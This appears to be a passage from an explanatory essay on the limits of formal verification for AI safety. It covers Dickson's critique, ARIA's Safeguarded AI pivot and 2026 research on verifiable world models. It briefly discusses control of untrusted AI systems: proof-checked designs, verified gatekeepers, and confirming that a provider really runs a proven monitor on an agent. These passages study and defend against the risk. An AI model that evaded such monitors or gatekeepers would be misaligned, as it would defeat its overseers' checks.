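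*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool to check software for the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software.

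Modelling is far harder in biology. Dickson says researchers would have to simulate a new virus's effects on a human body over years to predict precisely whether it would harm people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a perfect simulator, researchers would need detailed data about the body's starting state. The data from mapping about a millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes.

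*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, agrees that this kind of biology is far beyond the state of the art. The talk supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work.

Dalrymple and colleagues want to bound the risk from new DNA sequences, as well as prove that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain listed pathogens. Dickson criticised the first goal. One reader objected that this goal was more ambitious than the proposals required, since the second doesn't require simulating the human body.

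The two goals differ in how well they generalise. A machine with a list of known pathogens is like a refund rule with a list of known tools. We can prove that the machine blocks everything on its list, but it will allow a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed. A guarantee that covered unseen sequences would need the biological knowledge that Dickson says is missing.

Another commenter found the same difficulty in software. A developer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. Even stating that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server is much harder, because the proof would need a description of every system the program might affect. Omohundro replied that his aim was narrower. He wants to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, and to have untrusted AI systems supply designs with proofs that trusted software can check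 with little computation.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications. The main public programme for guaranteed safe AI, funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since changed course, partly because AI improved so quickly. Dalrymple, who led the programme at first, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme had planned to pay for specialised AI that could use its verification tools. By November 2025, he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of these abilities anyway.

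The programme moved £18 million from the cancelled work to the tools themselves, according to its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026). The original plan also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper", but Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Dalrymple has become a technical adviser and the programme is focusing on cybersecurity.

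ARIA still wants to build world models of power grids, supply chains and clinical trials. But the first showcase Dalrymple suggested was a verified firewall for connections between critical systems, which is close to what Dickson thought formal methods could deliver. A firewall's inputs and outputs are data, so developers can specify much of what it must do without modelling people or biology.

Other researchers are trying to make learned world models easier to verify. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent build a symbolic version of its world model as it learns, and use it to detect departures from the specification. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error from simplifying the environment. Measuring that error directly addresses Dickson's objection, because a verifier can allow for an error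 of known size. But the paper is a proposal, and it gives evidence only that the separate pieces work, not that anyone has combined them for an open-ended agent.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey citing 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't make a world model safe to rely on. Errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions and can persist when the model is updated.

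Ammann proposes checking at run time whether new observations still fit the model, which could reveal some of these errors early. She also expects machines to do more of the proving, so trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. People will have to review these with particular care.

Anyone relying on a proof will also need evidence that it applies to the system they are using. Dickson raised this problem in 2024, and Ammann lists it among the programme's open challenges. For example, a shop that rents an agent from an online provider can read a proof about a monitor, but it still has to find out whether the provider is running that monitor.
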